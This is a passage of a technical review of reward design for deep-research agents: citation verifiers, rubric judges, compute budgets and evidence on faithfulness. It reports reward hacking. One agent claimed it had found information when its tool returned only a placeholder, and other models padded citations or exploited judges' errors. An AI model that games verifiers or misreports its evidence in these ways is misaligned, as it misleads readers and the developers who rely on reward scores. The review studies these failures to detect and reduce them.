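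Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this problem tool-call hacking. An agent rewarded only for correctly formatted tool calls and correct answers can score well without using what the tools return. They retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with such a reward and a larger set of tools. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that reads pages. This shows that it relied mostly on one tool, but the search results may still have influenced its answers. In a more direct test, they replaced a tool's response with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and went on to the next step. Ma and colleagues say this was typical, but they don't report how often it happened.

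Their remedy makes the agent begin each reasoning step by stating whether the last tool response was helpful and, if so, which numbered passages it will use. The reward is the average of three parts:

- **Citation.** A step earns +1 if its format is correct, the cited passages exist, and the agent cites passages only when it has called the response helpful. Otherwise it gets −1.
- **Sensitivity to evidence.** If the agent said "yes", a program replaces the cited passages with text on another subject and measures how far the probability of "yes" falls. If the agent said "no", the program inserts a passage that looks relevant and measures how far that probability rises.
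- **Answer.** Early in training, this part mostly measures whether the cited passages support the answer. As accuracy improves, it shifts towards whether the answer is correct.

For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 after the swap, the second part is 0.7. If it falls only to 0.85, the second part is 0.05, because the agent was almost as sure without the evidence. The main experiments test one step per rollout to limit the work.

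The 7-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 4 to 11 points higher than the retrained DeepResearcher on seven sets of short questions, according to an LLM judge. When Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool on a biomedical test, the agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. Training often collapsed without the term for support.

These results measure correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence that the agent stopped citing pages it hadn't used. Part of the gain may come from the initial fine-tuning on examples written by GPT-5. An agent can also pass the swap test by recognising whether a passage is on the right subject and then writing the answer from memory. Changing 1970 to 1972 in an otherwise identical article would be a harder test, because an agent that relied on the page would change its answer too.

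### Wrong credit under weak and strong judges

Few studies track how exploitation develops during training, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) do so in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The paper studies rubric criteria, such as whether an answer mentions a particular side effect, rather than citations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose verdicts did not affect training, then applied the same criteria to the same answers.

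Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

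In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The training judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the 7-billion-parameter model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

These rates are probably underestimates, because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if all three panel members reject it. The panel is sometimes wrong, but it agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

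Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all the medical criteria, according to the panel's majority. The share was much higher among newly credited criteria because a wrong verdict is one way an answer can gain a point. A developer who looked only at the 10% would greatly underestimate how much of the apparent progress was false.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated things as stated, or accepted text on the right subject that didn't make the required point. The mix hardly changed during training and was similar for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other judge.

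The stronger judge couldn't correct for what the rubric left out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content.

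Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They show the model the rubric, sample answers, and measure how likely the model would be to write those answers without the rubric. As training succeeds, this likelihood approaches the likelihood with the rubric. In all four main runs, the two were closest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score gave no such warning because it kept rising almost to the end.

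### Training against verifiers with known faults

A panel of models can share the training judge's mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a task that a program can score correctly. Sets of rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and the model must explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The exact verifier combines precision and recall for the cited features, with deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision.

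They then created seven types of faulty verifier and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each. The exact verifier scored every explanation but didn't affect training. The model started at 0.731 on rules it hadn't seen in training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | Fault | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
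| Sufficiency | Checks whether the cited features determine the decision, ignoring surplus ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Counts the necessary features cited, ignoring surplus ones | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | Randomly misreads which features the model cited | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | Same fault, more often | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | Same fault, more often still | 0.641 |
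| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Can't distinguish some related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| LLM judge | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

The model learned to exploit the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by citing more features, in one example eight when only three mattered. In the first run, the sufficiency verifier's score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. The outcome-only verifier did harm because almost every rollout gave the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. Noise of 15% or more also lowered the exact score, but it didn't teach the model to pad its explanations. The LLM judge did no measurable harm, though this was a single run.

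Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each verifier on pairs of explanations whose exact scores they knew. The sufficiency verifier ranked the worse explanation higher 21% of the time, and the verifier with 30% noise did so 31% of the time. The error rate alone therefore doesn't predict exploitation, which also depends on whether the verifier overrates explanations on average, as the sufficiency verifier does, and whether the model can easily produce the kind of explanation the verifier overrates. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend running this test before training and adding a precision term to any reward that ignores surplus citations.

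The size of the damage is uncertain. Training with the sufficiency verifier instead of the exact verifier lowered the exact score by 0.218 in the original experiment, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs with different software, hardware and settings. Several planned tests failed to explain the difference. An overall score can also hide the padding. On a set of real access rules, a model trained with the sufficiency verifier had the highest combined score of those tested, although it cited nearly every feature.

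### Implications for checks against page text

The features in that experiment are not web pages, but DR Tulu's citation check has a fault similar to the sufficiency verifier's, because it largely ignores surplus citations. A writer trained on that check alone would probably learn to attach more citations to each claim. The effect may be small in DR Tulu, because the rubric also shapes the reports and the citation reward was off for most of training.

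The rates that Mahmoud and colleagues measured shouldn't be applied to claim checks, because their judges had only the answer and the criterion. A claim verifier also has the cited page, which the writer can't change. But the writer can choose which page to cite and how to word the claim, and the verifier can still make the same kinds of mistake. It may accept a sentence because the page supports only half of it or is about the same subject. A better verifier would make fewer of these mistakes, but it wouldn't discourage copying or surplus citations unless the reward also penalized them.

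Developers can't copy the measure of new credits directly, because a writer makes different claims at each stage of training while a rubric's criteria stay the same. They could instead have a stronger judge recheck a sample of accepted claims every few hundred steps. If the judge rejected a growing share of them as the reward rose, the writer would probably be learning to exploit the verifier. Tracking the number of citations per claim and the amount of copied text would help show how it was doing so.

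## The computing cost of checking long reports against full pages

Computing the reward requires checking every claim in every report, and most of that compute goes to reading the cited pages. Rechecking a small sample of claims with a stronger judge takes little compute.

### A worked budget

Suppose a report makes 150 claims with an average of 1.5 citations each, so the verifier has 225 claim-page pairs to check. The report cites 40 different pages of 10,000 tokens each. Each training step uses 512 reports, for example eight attempts at each of 64 questions.

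The simplest method gives the verifier one claim at a time, along with the full text of the pages cited for it. With 225 claim-page pairs and 10,000 tokens per page, the verifier reads 2.25 million tokens per report, and it reads each of the 40 pages between five and six times on average. If it instead reads each page once and checks all the claims that cite it, the total falls to 0.4 million tokens. If it reads only a 500-token snippet for each pair, the total is 0.11 million.

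The last column of the table uses the price of GPT-4.1 mini, the model that judged DR Tulu's citations. *DeepFact* lists that price as $0.40 per million input tokens in December 2025.

| Method | Tokens read per report | Tokens read per step | Cost of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pages, claim by claim | 2.25 million | 1.15 billion | $461,000 |
| Full pages, grouped by page | 0.4 million | 205 million | $82,000 |
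| 500-token snippets | 0.11 million | 58 million | $23,000 |

For comparison, Chen, Parker and colleagues put the GPU cost of the entire final training run for their larger model (397 billion parameters) at under $450,000. More thorough reading is feasible in evaluations because they check each report only once, whereas training produces 512 new reports at every step. In their evaluation, Chen, Li and colleagues compare every claim with the crawled text of its cited pages.

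The table leaves out the verifier's output. If the verifier writes 200 tokens of reasoning for each of the 225 pairs, it produces 45,000 output tokens per report. Output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens at these prices, so the reasoning costs as much as reading 180,000 tokens. With snippets, the verifier's reasoning would cost more than its reading. Chen, Parker and colleagues save full reasoning for the hardest judgments.

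A reward based on the tool log can also take less compute than the table's estimates, because the verifier needs only the text that the agent received. If the tool returns the first 10,000 characters of each page, or about 2,500 tokens, reading 40 such extracts once takes 0.1 million tokens.

Searching for fresh evidence costs far more. DeepFact-Eval, the verifier from *DeepFact*, can run two rounds of five searches and keep up to 40 sources for one claim. With GPT-4.1, it costs $1.16 per claim, which would come to $174 for the example report and about $89,000 for one training step.

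### Checking several claims at once

Grouping claims by page cuts the reading by 82%, but the judge has to keep five or six claims apart and may credit one with evidence for another. Grouping also splits up the evidence for claims that depend on more than one page. A prompt that checks only the 20% revenue growth from the earlier example could include both documents. With grouping, the program has to collect the partial findings and add a final check.

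*DeepFact* measured how much accuracy its verifier loses when it checks related claims together to save computation. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Claims per group | Accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4% | 24% | 12% | $1.16 |
| 5 | 77.9% | 38% | 12% | $0.30 |
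| 10 | 76.3% | 44% | 11% | $0.21 |

Checking claims in groups of five reduces computation by 74% for a loss of 5.5 points, but the trade is worse than it looks because nearly all the additional errors are false positives, which a writer can learn to exploit. According to the formula in the discussion of verifier errors, a reward based on groups of five would preserve about 50% of the true difference between two reports, compared with 64% for single claims.

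A reward based on the log might lose less accuracy when claims are checked in groups. In *DeepFact*, the claims in a group also share their searches, so some of the errors may come from finding less evidence for each claim. Chen, Parker and colleagues check several claims against a document in one call, and they test different batch sizes first to avoid confusing the judge.

Inference software can avoid most of the repeated work if the prompt puts the page first and the claim last. The software can then process the page once, store the result and reuse it for the next claim. Each claim still gets its own verdict, but the stored results take up GPU memory.

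### Reading less of each page

In the legal reward that Chen, Parker and colleagues use, the judge reads the cited documents in chunks and stops when it reaches a verdict. Suppose a page has ten chunks, its evidence is equally likely to be in any of them, and 70% of claims have support. A supported claim takes 5.5 chunks on average and an unsupported one takes all ten. The average across all claims is 6.85 chunks, so stopping early saves just under a third of the reading.

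If the verifier also groups claims by page, most of this saving disappears, because it has to keep reading until it has settled every claim in the group. With five or six claims per page and no contradictions, it could stop early on only about 13% of pages.

Stopping early can also produce a wrong verdict. If an article opens with a trial's promising early result and ends with a correction, the judge may accept a claim based on that result before reaching the correction.

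Another approach is to search within the page and give the judge only the passages most similar to the claim. With three 500-token passages per pair, the judge reads 0.34 million tokens per report, hardly less than the 0.4 million for reading every page once. Retrieval therefore saves many tokens only if the judge gets one or two short passages, and then the search has to find the right ones. The search may miss support worded differently from the claim, or return a passage on the right subject that doesn't support the claim. GPT-Researcher, which selects passages by similarity, accepted nearly every claim in *DeepFact*'s test. The developers think it treated text on the same topic as support.

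A small model can also summarise each page for a larger judge. GPT-4.1 mini cost a fifth as much as GPT-4.1, so having it read all 40 pages costs the same as having the larger model read 80,000 tokens. If each summary is 1,000 tokens long, the larger model reads another 40,000. The total cost is equivalent to 120,000 of the larger model's tokens, about the same as for snippets, but the small model reads every page in full.

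The verdict then depends on the summary. Besides adding a case, the summary of English court guidance described earlier said that the court could let lay helpers speak for a litigant in "exceptional circumstances", a condition that the guidance doesn't contain. A judge checking a report against that summary would accept the same error. Summaries can also leave out the figure or qualifier that decides whether a claim is right. DeepFact-Eval's follow-up questions can recover such details, but answering them means going back to the full text, which reduces the saving.

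### Finding the evidence in a long page

Reading the full page helps only if the judge notices the relevant passage. *DeepFact* gives indirect evidence that access to whole documents helps. Four checkers that rely on search snippets recognised 37–58% of supported claims, compared with 88% for DeepFact-Eval. *DeepFact* explains that the evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread through a document rather than stated in one sentence. But some of the gap probably comes from DeepFact-Eval's more thorough search for documents.

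More reading doesn't always improve accuracy. When the developers gave GPT-Researcher a larger search budget, its cost per claim rose from $0.18 to $0.28 and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.3%.

General tests of long-text reading suggest a judge doesn't have to be large. In 2026, Chen, Parker and colleagues tested ten large language models on questions about long texts, some well over 100,000 tokens. Nine scored between 69.5 and 75.9 out of 100. Qwen3.6, with 35 billion parameters, scored 73.8. These scores can't be used as a judge's error rates, because the questions also require reasoning and a 10,000-token page is much shorter than the longest texts.

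To measure the effect of page length, a developer can have the judge check a set of claims against only the passages that support them, then against full pages with the supporting passage near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. If a verdict changes from supported to unsupported, the judge has probably missed the passage.

The position of a judge's misses matters as much as their number. If the judge misses 5% of the support near the top of a page and 25% near the bottom, a writer can earn more reward by using facts from opening paragraphs. Training would then teach the writer to neglect the later parts of its sources, where articles often put their methods and limitations.

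### Reusing pages and claims

A reward that loads cited documents itself, instead of taking their text from the log, has to fetch many of the same documents repeatedly. Chen, Parker and colleagues keep copies in the memory of each running process, in a file system that all the processes share, and in an archive that later runs can use. In a 125-step test, the program found 98.2% of its 329,389 lookups in the cache and sent only about 46 requests per step to the document service.

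That rate is probably higher than an open-web agent would get. The agents worked with a legal database, and the cache already held roughly 113,000 documents from earlier runs, to which the test added only 464. Caching also doesn't reduce how much the judge reads, which is the largest item in the worked budget.

On the open web, the main risk is that the stored copy of a page is outdated. If a page changes between two rollouts, the verifier may check the second report against text that its writer never saw. Storing each version under a hash of its text and recording that hash in the tool log would prevent this.

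Extracted claims can be reused too. Chen, Parker and colleagues extract claims once per report and give the list to every reward that needs it, including those for factuality and relevance. They use one call per paragraph during training and a series of calls in their final evaluation. The drawback of sharing the list is that one extraction mistake affects several scores. For example, a claim that the extractor misses is checked for neither factuality nor relevance.

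### Checking a sample, or using a smaller verifier

The verifier could check 30 randomly chosen claims instead of all 150. If the sources support 80% of the claims in one report and 90% in another, the less faithful report would score higher about one time in nine, even if the verifier made no mistakes. The writer can't predict which claims will be checked, so this noise should slow learning without teaching the writer a bad habit. Checking the most important claims would make better use of the same computation, but the writer might learn to put its weak claims where they are unlikely to be selected.

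Sampling claims saves much less when the verifier reads whole pages. Thirty claims, a fifth of the total, would have 45 citations to about 29 of the 40 pages, so the verifier would still do nearly three-quarters of the reading. The program could instead choose eight pages and check every claim that cites them. That would cut the reading to a fifth, but the scores would be noisier if the writer tended to misread whole pages rather than single facts.

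Using a small trained verifier is another way to reduce the computing needed. Computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses, so *MiniCheck*'s 770-million-parameter verifier needs about a ninetieth as much as a 70-billion-parameter judge. It could read all 2.25 million tokens, claim by claim, with the computing the larger model would need for 25,000, which is less than the larger model would need to read snippets. But the verifier is weak on tables and scattered evidence, as described earlier, and a writer in training has many chances to find such weaknesses.

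### What developers have spent

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built a faster version of VeriScore that shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computing. The original program works through an answer largely in sequence. Theirs sends the extraction requests for all the sentences together, runs the web searches in parallel, and then sends all the claims for checking in one batch. Each claim is still checked separately, so this shouldn't change the verdicts. But they also replaced VeriScore's own trained models, which fit on one GPU, with eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B, and that could change the verdicts.

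The eight copies ran on 32 H100 GPUs. Training the writer used another 32, and generating its answers used 8, so checking took 44% of the GPUs. The trained model's answers had about 40 claims each, roughly a quarter as many as the example report.

Chen, Parker and colleagues set aside 32 B200 GPUs for LLM judges throughout each stage of reinforcement learning:

| Model and stage | GPUs for rollouts and training | GPUs for judges | Judge compute relative to training |
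|---|---|---|---|
| Large, stage 1 | 208 | 32 | 15% |
| Large, stage 2 | 224 | 32 | 14% |
| Small, stage 1 | 96 | 32 | 33% |
| Small, stage 2 | 176 | 32 | 18% |

The percentages follow directly from the GPU counts, because the researchers assume that the judges' GPUs were as busy as the others. The percentages also cover every reward that uses a judge, including those for style, safety and legal drafting. The list of rewards marks factuality as used only for the small model, so the large model's 14–15% may include no claim checking. For the small model, 33% and 18% are upper limits on claim checking's share.

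The small model's percentages are higher because it trained on fewer GPUs with the same number of judges. A judge takes as long to read a cited page whatever the size of the model that wrote the report, so checking takes a larger share of a small developer's budget.

Slow judges can also hold up training. Chen, Parker and colleagues run generation, judging and training at the same time, so some reports come from a version of the writer up to five updates old. When a judge times out, the program fills in the average score of the other reports in the group. If three reports score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for factuality and the fourth check times out, the fourth report gets 0.7. The program then reduces the group's influence on training according to how many scores it filled in. Without this correction, a report could be rewarded or penalized because a server was busy.

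The run by Zhu and colleagues shows how much computing full-page checking would add for a small team. Their 140 steps of reinforcement learning took about 750 GPU-hours, or roughly four days on eight A100s. Their rubric judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. If that judge ran at 40% of the GPUs' peak speed, the reading in the worked budget would take about 2,150 GPU-hours when done claim by claim, 380 when claims are grouped by page, and 110 with snippets. Even grouped reading would increase the run's GPU-hours by about half, for a citation score that makes up a fifth of the reward.

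## Whether trained reports become more faithful

In three projects with figures from before and after training, the sources supported more of the reports' claims afterward. It is much less clear how much of this improvement came from the citation reward, because the same runs also rewarded other qualities, such as coverage, and usually began with fine-tuning on well-cited examples. Developers need to know this because checking claims can take a large share of a training budget.

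If the judge that supplied the reward also measures whether reports became more faithful, it will miss the same faults that it missed during training. A different model may catch some of them, though it can make some of the same mistakes as the first judge, and people are the best check on both.

### Legal reports labelled by the reward's own judge

Chen, Parker and colleagues tracked the labels that their legal reward gave to claims while they trained their smaller model, which has 35 billion parameters. The approximate shares at the start and end of the first stage of reinforcement learning were:

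| Label | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 47% | 65% |
| Uncited | 13% | 1% |
| Irrelevant citation | 19% | 14% |
| Partly supported or contradicted | 21% | 20% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other three. The share of contradicted claims peaked at 9% during the stage and ended close to its starting value.

The supported share of claims rose from 47% to 65%, and the writer's more frequent citing can't explain all of that gain. If the writer had only added citations to 12 of the 13 uncited claims in every hundred, the supported share would have reached 59% even if every new citation had been sound. Some of them probably would not have been. The judge accepted 54% of cited claims at the start (47 ÷ 87), and at that rate the supported share would have reached about 53%. By the end, the judge accepted 66% of cited claims (65 ÷ 99).

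So the writer changed something else as well. It may have chosen better sources or kept closer to what they said, which is what the reward is for. It may also have left out doubtful claims. Deleting 28 of every 100 claims, all of them unsupported, would raise the supported share from 47% to 65% without improving any sentence. The shares alone can't separate these explanations, but a rise in the number of supported claims per report would show that the writer did more than leave claims out.

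The contradicted claims are the most worrying part of the result because they can mislead a reader. Their share rose temporarily, possibly because the judge doesn't look for evidence when a paragraph has no citations. Once the writer adds a link, the judge reads the page and may find that it contradicts a claim previously counted as uncited. Some of the rise could therefore come from errors that were already there. But the share didn't end up clearly below its starting level, so this stage of training did little to reduce the most serious errors.

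The reward's own judge assigned all these labels, so some of the 18-point gain may come from the writer learning to make claims that the judge wrongly accepts. The writer was also earning other rewards during this stage, and the figures don't show what would have happened without the factuality reward.

The benchmark results for the finished models don't settle whether training makes reports more faithful. On a set of factuality benchmarks, the small model scored 61.1, up from 58.8 for the open model it was built on. The large model scored 73.7, down from 76.2. The factuality reward might explain why only the small model improved, since the list of rewards marks it as used only for that model.

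I would resist that reading if the only evidence were these four numbers, and there is a specific reason to distrust it.

The developers also released Snowdon, the same large base model retrained to follow different values, and it scored only 71.7. Retraining of that kind may therefore explain the large model's lower score. The models had search tools only where a benchmark provided them, so the scores may partly reflect memory.

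Both models improved on deep research tasks. The small one rose from 82.0 to 85.0 in law and from 68.0 to 78.6 in tax, and the large one rose from 87.3 to 88.9 in law and from 78.7 to 82.4 in tax. If the large model did train without the factuality reward, reports can improve by these measures without that reward.

### Citation scores from a different judge

The evidence for DR Tulu and for the agent in *DEEPRUBRIC* is better, because the model that graded their reports was from a different family than the one that scored citations during training. Both projects used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 100 questions about scientific literature, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. During training, GPT-4.1-mini scored citations for DR Tulu, and a Qwen model scored them for the agent in *DEEPRUBRIC*. The table combines figures from Shao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, and all the agents in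 it are built on Qwen3-8B.

| Agent and stage | Citation reward | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools | Never used | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu, fine-tuned | Not yet used | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu, step 1,000 | Off since step 650 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| DR Tulu, step 1,900 | Still off | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| DR Tulu, final model | On again since step 3,350 | 90.5 | 71.6 |
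| DeepRubric, fine-tuned | Not yet used | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric, step 75 | On | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| DeepRubric, final model (step 140) | On | 91.5 | 72.2 |

DR Tulu gained 25 points of precision and 20 of recall over the full course of reinforcement learning. These gains are too large to be noise, and they can't come only from fitting GPT-4.1-mini's grading biases, since they also appeared when Gemini did the grading.

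The change of judge still leaves some doubt, because the benchmark performs much the same check as the reward, comparing a claim with the text cited for it. A writer that had learned to copy sentences from its snippets would do well on both. Even the final models have a recall of only about 72, so more than a quarter of the claims that needed support didn't get it.

DR Tulu's agent had made its whole gain by step 1,000, and the citation reward had been on for only the first 650 of those steps. Over the next 900 steps without it, precision fell by 2.0 points and recall by 2.4. The final model, which trained with the reward on again, recovered its precision, but its recall is still 4.5 points below the figure at step 1,000.

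The changes after step 1,000 are small. When Shao and colleagues evaluated the finished model twice, its total scores on this benchmark were 88.3 and 87.2, so a two-point drop in one component could easily be chance. The pattern would also make sense if the model learned a habit from the reward and slowly lost it once the habit was no longer rewarded.

DeepRubric's figures suggest that imitation can produce much of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on just 200 examples written by GPT-5.1, after which it scored 83.9 for precision and 61.4 for recall. Those scores are 30 and 21 points higher than those of the untrained model in the first row, although the two agents used somewhat different search tools. Reinforcement learning added another 8 and 11 points. DR Tulu started reinforcement learning with lower scores, gained more from it and finished with almost the same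 scores. The size of the gain during reinforcement learning therefore reflects the earlier fine-tuning as much as the reward.

A system can also reach these levels by following a fixed sequence of steps. Ai2 ScholarQA, which runs Claude Sonnet this way, scored 92.4 for precision and 81.2 for recall on the same benchmark, higher than either trained agent on both. It uses a much stronger model than they do, so the comparison isn't a fair test of training. A developer who only wants well-cited literature reviews might still prefer it.

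### Turning DR Tulu's citation reward off

To isolate a reward's effect, a developer has to train two copies of a model that differ only in that reward. Shao and colleagues did this for part of their run. From step 650 to step 1,300, they trained two branches of the model with the same settings, except that only one kept the citation reward.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
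| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that DR Tulu's gains come from the rubric rather than the citation reward. That seems right for overall quality at this stage of training. The branch without the citation reward did slightly better on average, and it made many fewer calls to the judge.

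The experiment provides much less evidence about faithfulness. Both branches start from a model that had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so neither shows how an agent would behave if it had never trained with that reward. The main run also switched the reward off at step 650, so the branch without it follows the main recipe, and the other tests whether keeping the reward on would have helped. The experiment shows only that another 650 steps with the reward added nothing measurable to the totals.

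Those totals still partly reflect citation quality, because half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score depends on citations. The score is the plain average of four parts: rubric coverage, answer precision, citation precision and citation recall. If dropping the reward had lowered citation precision and recall by 10 points each, rubric coverage and answer precision would have had to rise by about 21 points combined for the total to come out 0.3 higher, as it did. In the main run at step 1,000, they were at 84.8 and 95.4, which left room for a combined gain of less than 20 points. A citation loss that large is therefore close to impossible, but a loss of two or three points on each citation measure could be hidden by better coverage.

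The same arithmetic helps explain some of the project's other experiments. In one set, Shao and colleagues compared different kinds of fixed rubric over 500 steps, all with the citation reward on. With a single general rubric for every question, the agent's scores fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points on HealthBench, ResearchQA and *DeepResearch Bench*, but rose by 7.2 on ScholarQA-CS2. The citation reward probably explains this gain, despite the ineffective rubric, because ScholarQA-CS2 gives half its marks for citations. The scientific training questions are a less likely explanation, since ResearchQA also asks academic questions and its score fell the most. This evidence is circumstantial, because the set had no run without the citation reward, but it points the other way from the branching experiment.

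Another experiment suggests that the judge doesn't have to be strong, at least when it has to read only short snippets. Shao and colleagues replaced the GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model that DR Tulu started from, and used it to write the rubrics and judge both rubrics and citations. After 1,000 steps, the ScholarQA-CS2 total had risen from 72.3 to 85.3, compared with 85.8 under the GPT judges. The total is an average of four parts, so a 13-point rise means the parts gained 52 points combined. Rubric coverage and answer precision could have gained at most 27.6 of those points, so citation precision and recall must have risen by at least 24 points between them.

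### Runs that don't separate the citation check

The reward described earlier, in which the rubric score limits the citation score, comes from *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its 35-billion-parameter agent scored 48.2 for report quality on *DeepResearch Bench*, just above OpenAI's agent at 47.0. The benchmark also has a procedure for checking citations, but the paper's main comparison doesn't use it.

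*QUEST* comes closest to testing citations with Mind2Web 2, a set of 120 tasks in which an answer has to meet explicit requirements and support them with sources. Its agent completed 30.7% of the tasks, compared with 28.0% for OpenAI's agent. A 30-billion-parameter version scored 28.6%, compared with 16.7% for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent of the same size. But the agents differ in their training data, their fine-tuning and how they manage long contexts. The training rubrics also follow the format of Mind2Web 2 and can include criteria for source attribution, so the agent may have learned the same skill from the rubric part of the reward as from the citation part.

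Xie and colleagues compared their agent before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning substantially improved its reports and slightly lowered its scores on two tests of difficult questions. But they added the rubric and the citation check in the same stage, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Another reason to want an outside judge is that GPT-5-mini, which decides whether a cited page supports a claim, also summarises each page for the agent during research and inserted the citations into the fine-tuning examples. If it misreads a page when summarising it, the agent may repeat the mistake in the report, and GPT-5-mini may then misread the page the same way and approve the claim. Training would reward the error, and a rising citation score wouldn't reveal it.

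In each of their ablations, Zhu and colleagues changed how they built the rubric and left the citation reward unchanged. In one test, they replaced three to five facts, such as names and dates, with plausible errors in each of 750 reports. A judge using their rubrics preferred the original report 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for rubrics that a model wrote from passages retrieved with the finished question. A good rubric therefore already penalises many factual errors, so if a model trained with both rewards becomes more accurate, either reward could be the cause.

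The experiments by Terzolo and colleagues are the least informative about faithfulness. They compared ordinary GRPO with a method that divides each reward among several skills, using the same overall reward for both. For deep research, the new method improved that reward by 0.7% ± 1.7% on questions held back from training. There was no separate measure of citations or independent evaluation of the reports.

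A higher reward can accompany lower quality. Shao and colleagues found that a model trained without any fine-tuning earned a higher reward than DR Tulu's usual starting point but did far worse on the benchmarks. They suspect that different judges and rubrics are part of the reason.

The agent trained by Terzolo and colleagues reviews its weaker attempts, grades itself on each skill and tries again. Late in training, a second attempt raised its grade for factual accuracy by up to about 2 points on a five-point scale, while its grade for citation practice hardly changed. The researchers think the program's check on citation format had already fixed most of the problem. It's also possible that the agent, grading its own work, couldn't tell when a citation was bad.

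### What human readers found

Human evaluators have compared reports from only one pair of these agents, DeepRubric and DR Tulu. Zhu and colleagues had three evaluators with research experience each judge the same 30 pairs of reports, one from each agent, without knowing which agent wrote which. The majority judgment decided the result for each pair.

| Question | DeepRubric better | Tie | DR Tulu better |
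|---|---|---|---|
| Are the claims accurate and backed by the sources? | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Are the citations present, relevant and correct? | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Which report is better overall? | 12 | 10 | 8 |

The numbers are small. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would occur about 13% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 almost half the time. Zhu and colleagues treat the result only as a check that the automatic scores point in the right direction.

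It also can't show whether a citation reward works, because both agents trained with nearly the same one. Comparing a trained agent's reports with those of its own fine-tuned version would be more useful. GopherCite is still the closest to this. Its raters found more answers plausible and supported after reinforcement learning than before, but those answers were short and each rested on a single quotation.

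*Beyond Correctness*, which also deals with short answers, reports that rewarding an agent when its reasoning agreed with the text it retrieved made the reasoning more faithful. This is encouraging, but an agent can reason correctly from a page and still overstate the page's finding when it combines twenty pages into a report.

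## When the fetched source is wrong, outdated or contradicted

A report can mislead its readers even if every sentence matches the cited page, because the page may be wrong or out of date, or may present only one side of a dispute.

### Three misleading sentences with perfect scores

Suppose an agent researches the Thousand Islands Parkway and fetches five pages. (Apart from the true date of the transfer, the details are invented.) A local history site dates the transfer to 1972, although it happened in 1970. Two traffic surveys count 900,000 cars a year in 2014 and 600,000 in 2025. One study finds that a lower speed limit reduced crashes, and another finds no effect. The agent then writes three sentences:

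| Sentence | Page cited | Problem | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The parkway changed hands in 1972." | History site | The page is wrong | 1 |
| "About 900,000 cars use the parkway each year." | 2014 survey | The figure is old | 1 |
| "The lower speed limit reduced crashes." | First study | Another study disagrees | 1 |

DR Tulu's citation reward would give this report 1.0. The newer survey and the second study are in the tool log, but the judge reads only the snippets cited for each claim. A careful judge might reject the second sentence if the cited snippet includes the survey's date, since a count from 2014 doesn't support a claim about the present. It would have no reason to reject the other two sentences.

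Correcting the sentences wouldn't raise the score, and expressing a justified doubt could lower it. For example, the sentence "The history site's date is probably a mistake" needs a source, so it scores 0 if the agent hasn't found one.

### Attributed and asserted claims

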